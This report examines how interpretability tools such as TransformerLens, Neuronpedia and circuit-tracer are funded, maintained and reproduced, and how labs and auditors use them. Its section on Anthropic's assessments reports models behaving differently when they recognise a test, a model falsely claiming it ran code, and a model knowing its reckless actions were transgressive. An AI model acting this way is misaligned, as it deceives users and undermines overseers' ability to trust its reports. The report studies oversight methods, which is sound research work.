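Neuronpedia began with much less. Its founder, Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer who had started several apps, wrote in an early post that its three-month grant would soon run out and that he had spent his own money on servers and other bills. In a later appeal on Manifund, *Platform for interpretability researchers, especially those creating/using Sparse Autoencoders*, he said he was working more than 70 hours a week, doing all the programming, design and bug fixing as well as finding grants. He said $500,000 would be ideal because he could then pay contractors to do much of this work.

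Decode Research now builds and operates the website, with Ashgro Inc. as fiscal sponsor, according to Neuronpedia's *Privacy Policy & Terms of Use* (2025). A fiscal sponsor receives and manages grants for a project that has no charity of its own, but it doesn't supply programmers. Using one gets around the problem of paying individuals, and several other AI safety groups in the Long-Term Future Fund's list used the same sponsor.

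Decode Research has already survived the departure of Curt, the team member with the strongest research background. After Curt decided to leave, Nanda asked the researcher David Chanin to apply for funding to work there, and paid the full amount (Manifund, *Support for SAELens and other Decode Research projects*). Nanda also suggested that the group apply for compute funding, and expected to pay for at least part of it (Manifund, *Decode Research compute for generating dashboards*).

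Nanda prompted at least three appeals for interpretability infrastructure, including the one for TransformerLens, and paid for all or part of at least two. This seems to have worked well. Someone who uses the tools can see their value without a long application, and small sums arrived when the projects needed them. But two of the field's best-known tools have relied on the same donor. If Nanda lost interest or ran out of money, both could be short of funds at once.

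Neuronpedia is one of the field's successes, but it still depends heavily on its founder, Lin. In April 2026, ecosyste.ms listed the repository under Lin's personal GitHub account, whereas TransformerLens has an organisation's account.

### Companies and foundations

Companies can spend more than any of these donors. Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* reports that investors, including Anthropic, put $50 million into the firm less than a year after its founding. The Long-Term Future Fund gave out just under $35 million in its whole existence, across more than 820 grants, according to EA Funds. But Goodfire's investors expect a return, and their money was for research and for Ember, a platform the company was developing with its customers. Such spending can advance interpretability a great deal without maintaining any open library.

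Large AI companies have a mixed record of maintaining the open tools they release. Maintenance lapsed on Lucid, OpenAI's code for explaining neurons and OpenAI's Transformer Debugger, even though the companies could easily have afforded a maintainer. Hugging Face releases new versions of Transformers frequently, probably because its business depends on people using the library. A company's backing seems most valuable when the company itself needs the tool. Users can't easily tell how long that backing will last, because the company may not announce a change in priorities.

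A foundation offers some protection against such changes. It can hold a project's name and accounts so that no single company owns the project, which lets several companies contribute without giving a rival control. The best example among related tools is the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox. A Linux Foundation body backs it, and it was one of only two long-lived tools still active in Owotogbe and colleagues' study.

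One case can't show that the foundation kept the tool active. SecML Malware was the other old and active tool, and foundations may prefer projects that already look healthy. Among 2,856 GitHub projects that had become unmaintained, Coelho and colleagues found that those owned by organisations had lasted only slightly longer than those owned by individuals. But a GitHub organisation can be just two friends sharing a project name, so this is weak evidence about foundations with staff and rules. Joining a foundation doesn't usually pay anyone to write code either. It would have given TransformerLens a more secure legal home in 2025, but Meyer would still have needed $10,000.

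### Contributors help more than attention does

In *Social Popularity of GitHub Projects*, Kaushik and Chahal (2026) followed more than 73,000 repositories and concluded that contributors were the most important factor in how long a project survived. They also found that too much public attention harmed projects, especially those with readable code and good documentation, but that having more contributors offset some of the harm.

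The study used an accelerated failure time model, which estimates how much each factor stretches or shortens the time until a project goes inactive. A simplified version with attention $a$ and contributors $c$ looks like this:

$$\ln T = \beta_0 + \beta_1 a + \beta_2 c + \beta_3\,ac + \varepsilon$$

$T$ is the time to inactivity, and $\varepsilon$ covers everything the model leaves out. The term with $ac$ lets the effect of attention depend on the number of contributors. One extra unit of attention multiplies the lifetime by $e^{\beta_1+\beta_3 c}$. With invented values of $\beta_1=-0.3$ and $\beta_3=0.1$, one extra unit would shorten the life of a project with one contributor by 18%, since $e^{-0.2}\approx0.82$, and lengthen the life of one with five contributors by 22%. The real model has more factors and lets them change over time.

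Kaushik and Chahal propose that attention harms a project by creating demands on its maintainers. Visitors ask for support and suggest features outside the project's scope, and good documentation makes it easier for more of them to do so. The maintainers then spend their time answering and eventually burn out. Very large projects such as Linux cope because companies employ full-time developers to work on them.

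This explanation is plausible for interpretability tools with a single maintainer, but the study can't rule out other explanations. A popular project with clear code and full documentation may stop getting updates because it is finished. Popular projects also differ from obscure ones in ways that no statistical model fully captures.

Publicity attracts some help, but more attention. Hongbo Fang and colleagues estimated that tweeting about a project raised its stars by 7% on average and its number of contributors by 2%, according to Carnegie Mellon University. For a tool with 100 stars and 50 contributors, that is seven more stars and one more contributor. An extra reliable contributor could easily justify the effort, but most newcomers to a project need someone to review their work. In early 2024, around 20 TransformerLens contributors were waiting for a review.

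Simple counts are a poor guide to which projects will last. Yehudi, Goble and Jay (2023), in *Individual context-free online community health indicators fail to identify open source software*, monitored 38 projects for a year, many of them scientific. Funding, staffing, documentation and response times varied enormously, and similar numbers often meant different things in different projects. None of the 38 was abandoned, and one closed as planned. With no abandoned projects to compare against, the study couldn't have identified warning signs. It does show that projects can last at least a year with very different resources, so a funder would learn more from talking to a maintainer than from a dashboard.

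### Handing over before leaving

A project's bus factor is the number of people who would have to be hit by a bus before work on it stopped. For many research tools it is one. Some tools survive after that person leaves. Malviya Thakur and colleagues cite a study of 1,932 popular GitHub projects in which many lost their developers within a few years, but some continued under new ones. Yehudi and colleagues give the example of CVS, a program for tracking changes to code. Its developers discontinued it in 2008, but a direct successor published a new version in 2023.

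Interpretability tools usually have far fewer users than CVS, so a departing maintainer can't count on a stranger taking over. *10 quick tips for making your software outlive your job* (2025) advises researchers in this position, amid cuts to science budgets in countries such as Mexico and Brazil. Its reading list includes a guide to software licences for scientists and an introduction to the Journal of Open Source Software. Without a licence, other people generally have no legal right to modify the code and publish the result. A paper in a software journal gives the developer something to cite, which slightly reduces the credit problem.

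TransformerLens's second handover also offers practical lessons. Larson contributed for several months before taking charge, which gave Meyer time to explain the new design and let Larson find out what the job involved. The repository already belonged to an organisation's account, so the project kept its address and history. Meyer had also written down rules on breaking changes, so a new maintainer didn't have to guess what users expected.

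A departing maintainer also needs to hand over the right to publish releases. With access to Lucent's PyPI account, a successor could have released a fix from one of the forks to everyone who used the standard installation command. A maintainer can add a second trusted person to such an account in a few minutes, but getting access can be very difficult once the maintainer has stopped answering email.

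## What does abandonment cost reproducibility and cumulative research?

When nobody takes over a tool, researchers may be unable to rerun old results or compare numbers from different tools, and they may write the same functions again. All three problems are common in interpretability. Abandonment contributes to each, but many of the faults were already in the code when it was released.

### Old results that won't rerun

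*The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, February 2026) provides the most direct evidence on whether interpretability code works. It tested 30 research projects using MechEvalAgent, an AI agent built on Anthropic's Claude Code. The agent reads a project's plan, code and report, runs the code, tries to reproduce the results and fills in a pass-or-fail checklist.

Ten of the projects were human-written repositories from published research. An AI research agent had produced the other twenty, ten to replicate known results and ten to answer open questions, such as how a model represents sarcasm.

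More than 90% of the projects failed at least one reproducibility check. Code quality checks failed 60% of the time on average. 80% of projects failed at least one check on coherence, which includes whether the conclusions match the results.

These rates are a poor guide to the effects of abandonment. Two-thirds of the sample was code that an AI agent had just written, so it was too new to be out of date. Nine of the ten human-written projects came from papers dated 2024 or 2025. The human-written repositories passed slightly more of their checks (78.9%) than the AI-written replications (75.0%) and answers to open questions (75.7%). If poor maintenance were the main cause of failure, the older human code should have done worse.

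The checklist was also strict. The code-quality checks count duplicated or irrelevant code as a failure, so the 60% figure doesn't mean that 60% of the code crashed. MechEvalAgent judged each project three times, and a project passed a check only if it passed all three times. Human reviewers agreed with more than 80% of its verdicts overall, but with only 30–40% of those on duplicated code.

Bai and colleagues give no separate rate for failures caused by dependencies. Their examples show a mixture of causes:

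| What went wrong | Who wrote the code | Likely origin |
|---|---|---|
| Incompatibility with another program's interface | Humans | Probably lapsed upkeep |
| Missing packages or failed set-up | Both | Lapsed upkeep, or incomplete instructions from the start |
| No code for two reported analyses | Humans | Incomplete publication |
| Notebook with an unclosed bracket | Humans | Faulty file |
| Score computed on only 20 examples | AI agent | Poor reporting |
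| "Strongly supports" a circuit that kept −4.2% of the model's performance | AI agent | Unjustified conclusion |

The score computed on 20 examples comes from a project on how GPT-2 completes acronyms, such as "CEO" for "Chief Executive Officer". The AI research agent had found a circuit for this and reported a correlation of 0.66 as evidence that the circuit worked. MechEvalAgent followed the written instructions, used the whole dataset, and got 0.72. The original code had used only the first 20 examples, which the report didn't mention. The code ran without trouble, so maintaining it would not have prevented the discrepancy.

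The missing analyses were from a paper on erasing concepts from language models. The paper reported what probes (simple classifiers trained on activations) could still detect and how well the method resisted attacks, but the repository had no code for training the probes or running the attacks. Later changes in other software can't explain the missing code, but a user could still have asked a responsive maintainer for it. Abandonment leaves a tool's original faults unrepaired, as well as any new ones.

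*Competition of Mechanisms* (2024) studied how models choose between a fact they have learned and a contrary statement in the prompt. Its code was public when other researchers tried to reproduce it, but it was spread over several branches (parallel versions) of the repository, and many scripts needed significant changes before they worked. The researchers merged the code and translated the plotting scripts from R to Python, according to *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025). The code was split across branches from the start, but the scripts may have failed either because of newer dependencies or because they had never worked on other computers.

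Researchers can sometimes recover a result without the old code. In *MURANO*, Bayat Makou, Böge and colleagues (2026) rebuilt parts of two well-known studies to demonstrate a new library. One study covers indirect object identification, in which GPT-2 should complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Using the new code, they found the same three attention heads that most favour the right name and the same two that most oppose it. But a reported effect of certain earlier heads on those three appeared in only two of them.

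The other study found a direction in Llama 2 13B's activations that separates true statements from false ones. In a new implementation, adding this direction while the model processed false statements moved its judgement 88% of the way towards "true", compared with 85% in the original. Probe accuracy differed more, by up to 10.53 percentage points across 24 comparisons. The new implementation therefore reproduced the main findings but not some of the detailed numbers. Less famous studies would probably be harder to rebuild, because fewer people know the details the papers leave out.

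None of these studies measures how much abandonment itself harms reproducibility or cumulative research. To measure this, researchers would need to start with repositories that ran correctly at publication, rerun them every year or so, record which failures came from changed dependencies, time the repairs, and compare maintained repositories with abandoned ones. For recent papers, missing code and poor reporting probably cause more failures than lack of maintenance does. Maintenance may matter more for older code, since Lucid's notebooks worked until Colab changed.

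### Rhymes planned in advance

Outsiders can't rerun some published experiments, however well the tools are maintained. In 2025, Anthropic researchers reported that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans rhymes before writing a line. Given the prompt "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," the model could write a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model began the second line. Suppressing those features and injecting one for "green" changed the ending, but only when the researchers did so at the line break. In a separate test on 25 poems, injecting a feature for another word made the line end in that word 70% of the time.

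The evidence came from a private model and a private cross-layer transcoder. This kind of transcoder is related to the sparse autoencoder, and its features can affect several later layers. *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, September 2026) tried the intervention on seven combinations of four open models, with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters, and six open transcoders.

Part of the pattern held. In all seven combinations, the intervention worked at only one position in the prompt. But that position was at or next to the end of the prompt, just before the rhyming word, rather than at the line break. Only two combinations gave the injected word a high enough probability (0.48 and 0.85) to change what the model wrote.

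Jacopin then intervened at the line break and let the model write the whole last line. In one combination, the injected word "around" became the first word in 703 of 720 lines. A typical result was "Around the town, she went about," where the intervention changed the first word but not the original rhyme.

In a final test, which needed no transcoder, Jacopin replaced all of the model's activations at the line break with those from a nearly identical poem that called for a different rhyme. The new rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement, a difference that could easily be chance. The test could have detected an effect on as few as 1.4% of lines, but it covered only one model, Gemma 2 2B.

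The attempt reproduced neither the special role of the line break nor any sign of a plan stored there. Jacopin treats this as a limit on where the finding holds rather than a refutation, which seems right, since Claude 3.5 Haiku is far larger and planning may appear only in bigger models. Jacopin also had to find features differently, because no software for Anthropic's method worked with these transcoders on a consumer graphics card. Anthropic had not published how strongly it steered the model, and the best strength in the open models ranged from 1 to 25, depending on the combination.

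The work also uncovered several errors that had produced no error message:

- A hook in earlier code by Jacopin read activations from the wrong side of a layer's neurons. Three rhyme features seemed to be active there, with values of 0.98, 0.25 and 0.36. At the correct hook, all three were exactly zero.
- The code made a wrong assumption about the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. On Qwen3 models, it measured the probability of "self" when it should have measured "myself".
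- A change in the software used to run the models moved one of the main probabilities from 0.777 to 0.687, although the weights were identical.

Pinning the software would have prevented only the last of these. The wrong hook and the wrong token were ordinary bugs, which new code can contain as easily as abandoned code. When a library is widely used, more people are likely to notice that a number looks wrong. Checks on the features' outputs had missed the wrong hook. Jacopin found it by checking whether the transcoder could reconstruct the layer's output from the activations it received.

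### Scores that depend on the implementation

Even when all the code runs, researchers can give the same circuit very different scores. They test a circuit by replacing the activations of everything outside it, which is called ablation. The circuit's faithfulness is the share of the model's preference for the right answer that remains after ablation.

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had used the same procedure to measure faithfulness. Researchers can replace an activation with zero, with an average over many texts, or with its value on a different text. They can replace a component's whole output or only what it sends to one other component, at every word or only at chosen ones. The original study of the "Mary and John" circuit in GPT-2 reported a faithfulness of 87%, but other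 reasonable procedures gave scores above 100% or below 0% for the same circuit.

Even the order of the arithmetic matters. Let $M_i$ be how strongly the full model prefers the right name in sentence $i$, and $F_i$ how strongly the circuit does. A researcher can average the preferences first and then divide, or divide first and then average:

$$\frac{\sum_i F_i}{\sum_i M_i}\qquad\text{or}\qquad\frac{1}{n}\sum_i\frac{F_i}{M_i}$$

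With two invented sentences, the results are already far apart:

| | Full model | Circuit | Circuit as a share of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence 1 | 4 | 2 | 50% |
| Sentence 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 150% |
| Average first, then divide | 2.5 | 1.75 | 70% |
| Divide first, then average | – | – | 100% |

Dividing first gave substantially higher scores on the real circuit. A reader who sees only "faithfulness" in a paper can't tell which calculation produced the scores.

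Miller and colleagues also showed that the choice of ablation can change which circuit counts as correct. They used a tiny model built from a known program that calculates the proportion of characters so far that are the letter "x". One of the model's connections carries only each character's position, which is the same for every text of a given length. Replacing this information with the value from another text of the same length changes nothing, so the connection seems unnecessary, but replacing it with zero destroys the information and makes the connection seem essential.

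An earlier study had used this model to test three automatic methods for finding circuits. The methods used values from other texts, but the study judged them against the answer that using zeros would give, and they seemed to make mistakes. All three found the circuit perfectly when they were judged against the answer for values from other texts and two of them were adapted to work on individual connections.

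These disagreements about method would exist even if somebody maintained every tool, but they are harder to resolve when each method has its own unmaintained repository. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues point out in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) that each repository hard-codes one choice of ablation, and that changing the choice can reverse the ranking of methods. To compare three methods fairly, a researcher might have to get three old codebases running and rewrite part of each, whereas a shared library can make the ablation a setting.

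Shared libraries don't fully solve the problem, because their defaults can change. TransformerLens, for example, stopped simplifying weights automatically. Results also depend on a researcher's own settings. When Jacopin compared two kinds of transcoder on Llama, one kind seemed to have no effect, raising the chosen word's probability by less than 0.000001. With a corrected rule for ranking its features, the increase was at least 0.87.

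Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) wrote in *MIB* that the metrics for circuits were "largely not standardized", and they released a common benchmark with fixed tasks and fixed replacement texts. The benchmark also has a private test set, on which researchers can score their methods only by submitting results to an online leaderboard.

The benchmark scores a method at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them. This stops a method from looking better because its authors picked a convenient size. For a circuit $C$ in a model $N$, faithfulness is

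$$f(C)=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(N)-m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ measures the preference between two possible answers, and $\varnothing$ is the model with every component replaced. If $C_k$ is the circuit that keeps a share $k$ of the connections, the two scores are

$$\text{CPR}=\int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk,\qquad \text{CMD}=\int_0^1 |1-f(C_k)|\,dk$$

The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is higher for methods that find components that help the model do the task. The circuit-model distance (CMD) measures how far a method's circuits are from behaving like the whole model, so zero is best. Researchers had been calling both properties "faithfulness". Suppose a method's circuits have a faithfulness of 0.5 over half the range of sizes and 1.5 over the other half. Its CPR is 1, the same as for circuits that match the model at every size, but its CMD is 0.5.

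The common test has already revealed differences that would not show up in a paper that used one model. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition based on the benchmark. One new method had a nearly perfect CMD of 0.02 for the "Mary and John" task on GPT-2, but 0.57 on Qwen 2.5, not much better than the 0.72 for random circuits.

Adoption has been modest so far. Only four teams entered the competition, with ten methods between them. The method with the strongest CPR scores had results for only three of the 11 model-task combinations that Arad and colleagues list, and the largest model in the benchmark has eight billion parameters. The benchmark requires everyone to use the same kind of ablation, but it doesn't establish which kind is right. Its private test set depends on a hosted leaderboard, so this test will also need a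 maintainer.

### New libraries for old functions

Researchers keep publishing new interpretability libraries, many of which do similar things. If they were mainly replacing abandoned tools, the duplicated work would be a direct cost of abandonment. The developers of four of these libraries give other reasons:

- Interpreto covers two kinds of explanation: which input words mattered, and which concepts the model used. Poché, Mullor and colleagues (2025), in *INTERPRETO*, write that existing libraries often split these functions between packages, and that some lack documentation or ways to measure quality.
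- CircuitKIT finds, tests and applies circuits. Seth and colleagues built it because the existing methods were in separate paper repositories with incompatible file formats.
- InterpKit offers many common operations through short commands. Its developer, z4nix, in *InterpKit*, complains that each existing library supports few architectures, and that researchers often have to rewrite their hooks when they change models.
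- Arrakis is a toolkit for running and recording experiments. Its developer wanted to test ideas faster and to learn about the field, according to *Arrakis*.

None of these four explanations mentions an abandoned predecessor. The developer of Arrakis used TransformerLens regularly and admired it. When a commenter asked what was wrong with the existing tools, the developer replied that TransformerLens lacked shortcuts for common operations, such as switching off attention heads.

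Poor maintenance may still have contributed. Adding those shortcuts to TransformerLens would have spared others from learning a new library, but in early 2024 nobody there had time to review the code. InterpKit's complaint about architectures also applies to the backlog TransformerLens had before version 3.0. So a library can lose potential contributors to new projects while people are still using it.

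The overlap between tools is considerable. In August 2026, Bayat Makou and colleagues checked the public documentation of eight tools, including their own library, Murano, for seven functions:

| Function | Tools with built-in support, out of eight |
|---|---|
| Recording activations | 7 |
| Patching activations | 5 |
| Steering a model by adding a direction | 5 |
| Working with sparse autoencoders | 5 |
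| Measuring each component's contribution to a prediction | 3 |
| Recording or changing attention | 2 |
| Training probes | 2 |

Murano was the only library of the eight with built-in support for all seven. The comparison did not include InterpKit, which also lists commands for all seven. InterpKit can also search for circuits, which is CircuitKIT's main purpose, and measure the influence of input words, which is half of Interpreto's purpose. But the overlap is smaller than the function names suggest, because CircuitKIT offers 13 methods for finding circuits where InterpKit has one, and Interpreto offers ten for input words.

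Some of the new libraries reuse older ones. Interpreto reads activations through NNsight and takes most of its methods for learning concepts from Overcomplete. CircuitKIT is built on TransformerLens, and Murano on nnterp. This avoids a lot of repeated work, and the extra layer can also make experiments shorter to write. Murano's developers counted 17 statements for one experiment on GPT-2's attention heads in Murano, compared with 35 in NNsight.

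But each layer also adds a dependency. Murano relies on nnterp, which relies on NNsight, which runs models from the Transformers library, which uses PyTorch. If nnterp's developer stopped maintaining it, a change in Transformers could break Murano even if Murano's own developers were still maintaining theirs. CircuitKIT already lags behind TransformerLens. Its developers have tested it with version 2.18 and plan to add support for version 3.

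Independent implementations are also useful as checks on each other. Jacopin tested a new transcoder program against an existing one and found that they agreed on all 90 of the most active features compared. If everyone used the same library, a mistake in it could affect every result, and no one would have a second set of numbers to compare.

The time spent on duplicated work is unknown. The first version of Arrakis took its developer four or five months, but that included new features and time spent learning. None of the four developers estimates how much of their work repeated somebody else's.

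### What a frozen copy preserves

A published result may not need a maintained tool. If researchers save the exact code and software they used, other people can run the same experiment years later, even if every developer has moved on. This is a good argument for freezing the code in a paper repository, which also takes much less work than maintaining it.

There are three common ways to do it, and they preserve different things:

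| Method | What it keeps | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Pinned versions | A list of the exact version of every dependency | The packages themselves, which users still have to download |
| Container | The code, its packages, Python and much of the operating system, in one file | The hardware and its drivers, and often the model's weights |
| Archival deposit | The code, in an archive meant to last | The dependencies and weights, unless the authors deposit them too |

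Pinning TensorFlow 1.15 was no longer enough to run Lucid in Colab once Colab's Python became too new for that version. A container would have included the older Python, but users would have needed a computer that could run the container. Neither method would help if the repository disappeared, but an archival deposit would preserve a copy.

Repositories don't often disappear. In *Cited But Not Archived*, Escamilla, Klein and colleagues (2024) checked links to GitHub and three similar sites in a collection of 2.6 million papers and found that 93.98% still worked. Software Heritage, a nonprofit archive of source code, had copies of 68.39% of the repositories. Among the repositories whose links had died, about a third (932) were in neither Software Heritage nor any of the web archives searched, and were probably lost.

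About 24% of links to Bitbucket no longer worked, compared with 5% of links to GitHub. When Software Heritage had no copy of a repository at the time a paper cited it, it made its first copy an average of 443 days later. Authors can avoid this wait by asking Software Heritage to save the repository. Still, with 94% of links working overall, a reader is much more likely to find code that won't run than to find no code.

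Freezing a project also preserves its mistakes. A frozen copy of the acronym project would give 0.66 every time, because it would always use the same 20 examples. MechEvalAgent found the discrepancy because it followed the instructions instead of repeating the original calculation. A frozen copy of the rhyme experiments would likewise have kept the wrong hook and gone on reporting active features.

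Frozen tools can also be hard to use together. The instructions for EleutherAI's library for explaining features specify version 0.3 of NNsight, while Poché and colleagues require version 0.5.1 or later for Interpreto. A researcher who follows both sets of instructions can't install the two libraries in the same environment. They can keep the tools in separate environments and pass files between them, but then they have to write and maintain the code to do so. The developer of InterpKit strongly recommends installing it in a separate environment because its pinned dependencies could clash with software the user already has.

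A frozen copy's greatest limitation is that it usually can't be applied to a new model, because only later versions of Transformers support new architectures. Adapting the old code may take more than renaming a few parts, because the differences between models' code partly reflect real differences in design, as Dumas notes. In the MechEvalAgent study, only human-written repositories failed checks on whether their findings or methods carried over to new settings. Bai and colleagues attribute these failures partly to demonstration code written for particular architectures.

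This would matter less if researchers could assume that a finding about one model was true of others. But Trott (2025) argues in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* that the field has no clear principles for deciding when findings generalize. Trott studied attention heads that attend to the previous token, using nine separately trained copies of each of four small Pythia models. In all four sizes, these heads emerged at about the same point in training, after roughly two billion tokens, but their positions in the network were much less consistent. A list of these heads in one model is therefore little help in finding them in another, and a researcher has to run the method again.

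*Competition of Mechanisms* studied GPT-2 and Pythia 6.9B. The researchers who reproduced it added Llama 3.1 8B, which TransformerLens could already load. Without that support, they would have had to write their own hooks for Llama.

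## Can labs and auditors rely on shared interpretability tools?

A researcher can usually choose a model that existing tools support, but someone assessing a company's newest model has to work with that one. Their options depend mainly on how much access they have to the model. The lab that built it has full access. An outside auditor may get access to its activations or weights, or may only be able to send prompts and read the replies.

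| Who is assessing the model | What they need from shared software | Effect if it is abandoned |
|---|---|---|
| The lab, with its own tools | General libraries such as PyTorch, and ideas from public research | Small, because its own engineers can repair or replace what they use |
| An auditor with access to the internals | A tool that runs on this architecture and that people outside the lab have tested | The auditor has to repair it, perhaps to a deadline, or rely on the lab's tools |
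| An auditor who can only send prompts | Programs that send prompts and score replies | None directly, because interpretability tools can't run without activations |

An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the weights. Anyone studying such a model is in much the same position as the auditor with access, but without the lab's engineers to ask for help.

### Anthropic's assessments of its own models

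Anthropic has used interpretability in several assessments of its models. Its 2025 *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* has a long section on what the model represented internally during testing. The researchers found features that seemed to represent artificial or test-like situations. According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, these features were active when the model read emails designed to trick it into blackmail. When the researchers suppressed the features, the model mentioned being tested much less often. In some cases it also behaved worse, though still at least as well as earlier Claude models.

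This evidence is useful, and someone limited to prompts couldn't have produced it. They could have counted how often Sonnet 4.5 said it was being tested, but not suppressed its recognition of the test to see what changed.

Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder on a snapshot of Claude Mythos Preview, at a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. An unofficial summary, *White-Box Interpretability*, lists features such as "strategic manipulation" and "security bypass".

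Anthropic's more recent assessments use natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, explain how they train two language models together. One receives an activation and writes a description of it. The other receives only the description and tries to reconstruct the activation. Both start as copies of the model under study, although the second keeps only its earlier layers. The better the reconstruction, the more information the description must have carried. The researchers measure this with the fraction of variance explained:

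$$\text{FVE}=1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2}$$

Here $h$ is the original activation, $\hat h$ the reconstruction and $\bar h$ the average activation. A score of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than guessing the average every time, and 1 means it is perfect. The autoencoders in the paper scored 0.6 to 0.8.

They helped to explain a fault in an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case it replied in Russian, and the descriptions suggested that the model had fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the response had not.

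Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, describes a more automated process. A Claude-based agent read transcripts that monitoring had flagged as concerning and looked for places where the descriptions went beyond what the model had written. Claude then grouped the findings, and people reviewed the groups.

In one transcript, the model rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game and reported that "in my runs v2 wins decisively", but it had no way to run code. The descriptions at those words included the phrase "never actually ran it in the session". A careful reader of the conversation could also have spotted the false claim, but the descriptions suggest that the model represented it as invented, which would make it more than a careless mistake. Anthropic did not consider any of the findings a sign of significant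 misalignment. In its June card for Mythos 5, Anthropic had reported that its interpretability analyses indicated the model knew some of its reckless actions were transgressive.

These findings can affect important decisions. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) claims that severe, pervasive and unknown misalignment is unlikely given the company's alignment assessment, which includes this kind of analysis.

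The sparse autoencoder and the natural language autoencoders were internal tools trained on Anthropic's own models, so it probably would have made little difference to them if a public library had stopped being maintained. Internal tools can also be abandoned, for example when a team leaves, but outsiders would be unlikely to hear about it. All these examples come from one company, so they don't show how much other labs use interpretability before a release.

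### A public version of circuit tracing

In May 2025 Anthropic released circuit-tracer, a library that lets other people study open models with the method Anthropic used in its work on rhyme planning. The library produces an attribution graph, a diagram of how features influenced each other and the model's output. *Circuit-Tracer*, by Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, describes the existing tools for finding, displaying and checking such circuits as complex and spread across several libraries.

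According to Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski developed the library in the company's fellowship program, mentored by two Anthropic researchers. Decode Research connected it to Neuronpedia, which hosts the graphs. The first examples used Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. PyPI's *Attribution graphs and circuit tracing for language model interpretability* now lists transcoders for larger models, including OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B and versions of Gemma 3 with up to 27 billion parameters. Claude is not on the list, so outsiders can use the method but can't repeat Anthropic's findings on the original models.

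The public version has been maintained regularly. Decode Research's *Releases* lists six versions between August 2025 and 18 April 2026. The August version added cross-layer transcoders, the kind Anthropic had used. In January the developers let users load models through NNsight as well as TransformerLens, so users no longer had to wait for TransformerLens to support a new architecture. They still needed transcoders trained on their model, and sometimes had to specify where the model's parts were. The project officially joined Decode Research in February, and volunteers contributed several later improvements.

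The library has a better record than Lucid or OpenAI's code for explaining neurons. Its maintenance doesn't depend on a fellowship, and more than one person has contributed to it. But anyone who relies on the public version depends on Decode Research's funding.

In May 2026 Anthropic did much the same with natural language autoencoders. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released their training code and several trained autoencoders for open models, along with a Neuronpedia page where people can try them. Neuronpedia now hosts the public interface for both methods, so its closure would affect users of both.

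### A record of the exact tool

A bug in circuit-tracer shows why an auditor needs to record more than a tool's name. A transcoder only approximates part of a layer's calculation, so an attribution graph includes error nodes for whatever the transcoder misses. Some transcoders also have a skip connection, a direct path from input to output. Until version 0.3.1, circuit-tracer left this path out when calculating the error.

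Suppose the correct output is 10, the features account for 6 and the skip connection accounts for 3. The error should be 1, but the faulty calculation gives 4. A reader of the graph would think the explanation missed 40% of the output instead of 10%. According to Decode Research, the bug affected graphs for Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 made with these transcoders. Anyone who had recorded the version could tell which of their graphs to recalculate.

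The version number may not be enough to identify the code either. The library's own citation points to Decode Research's repository, but the package on PyPI was built from another person's fork. The fork's owner may well be working with the official developers, and the code may be identical, but somebody who writes only "circuit-tracer 0.5.0" in a report hasn't said which code they ran.

Based on their study of robustness tools, Owotogbe and colleagues propose that organisations record such tools in an AI bill of materials, an inventory of the models, datasets and software in an AI system. Each entry would identify the exact code and how the evaluator ran it. It would also give the tool's maintenance status, the date somebody checked that status and the rule they used to decide it.

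For an interpretability result, an entry might look like this invented one:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Repository | decoderesearch/circuit-tracer |
| Version | 0.4.1, commit a2e9eb9 |
| Date of the run | 10 March 2026 |
| Dependencies | NNsight 0.6.1, with exact versions of PyTorch and Transformers |
| Settings | Gemma 3 1B, the transcoders used and the full prompt |
| Known limitations | Support for NNsight is experimental and may lack some functions |
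| Maintenance status | Active on 10 March 2026, with a commit in the past 180 days |

Filling this in would take a few minutes, and much of it could be automated. It would help explain differences like the one Jacopin found after a software change, but it wouldn't show that the tool was correct. For an internal tool, the commit number would be useless to the public, though it could help a regulator with the power to ask for the code.

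### Error rates and the right model

An auditor also needs to know how often a tool is wrong. Suppose a tool searches 1,000 transcripts for signs that a model privately suspects a test, and the model really does so in 20 of them. If the tool detects 80% of the real cases and wrongly flags 5% of the others, it produces 16 correct flags and 49 false ones:

$$\frac{16}{16+49}\approx 25\%$$

Only a quarter of the flags are right. If the tool flagged 1% of the cases it shouldn't flag, about 62% of its flags would be right. An auditor who doesn't know the false-alarm rate can't tell whether to take a flag seriously.

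Nobody has direct error rates for natural language autoencoders used this way, because there is no independent record of what a model believes. The FVE can't substitute for an error rate, because it measures how well the description allows another model to rebuild the activation. A score of 0.7 doesn't mean that 70% of the sentences are true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions often capture the general theme but get details wrong. For a passage about a historical dynasty, a description might name a king whom the passage never mentions. Claims that recur at several neighbouring words are more likely to be true.

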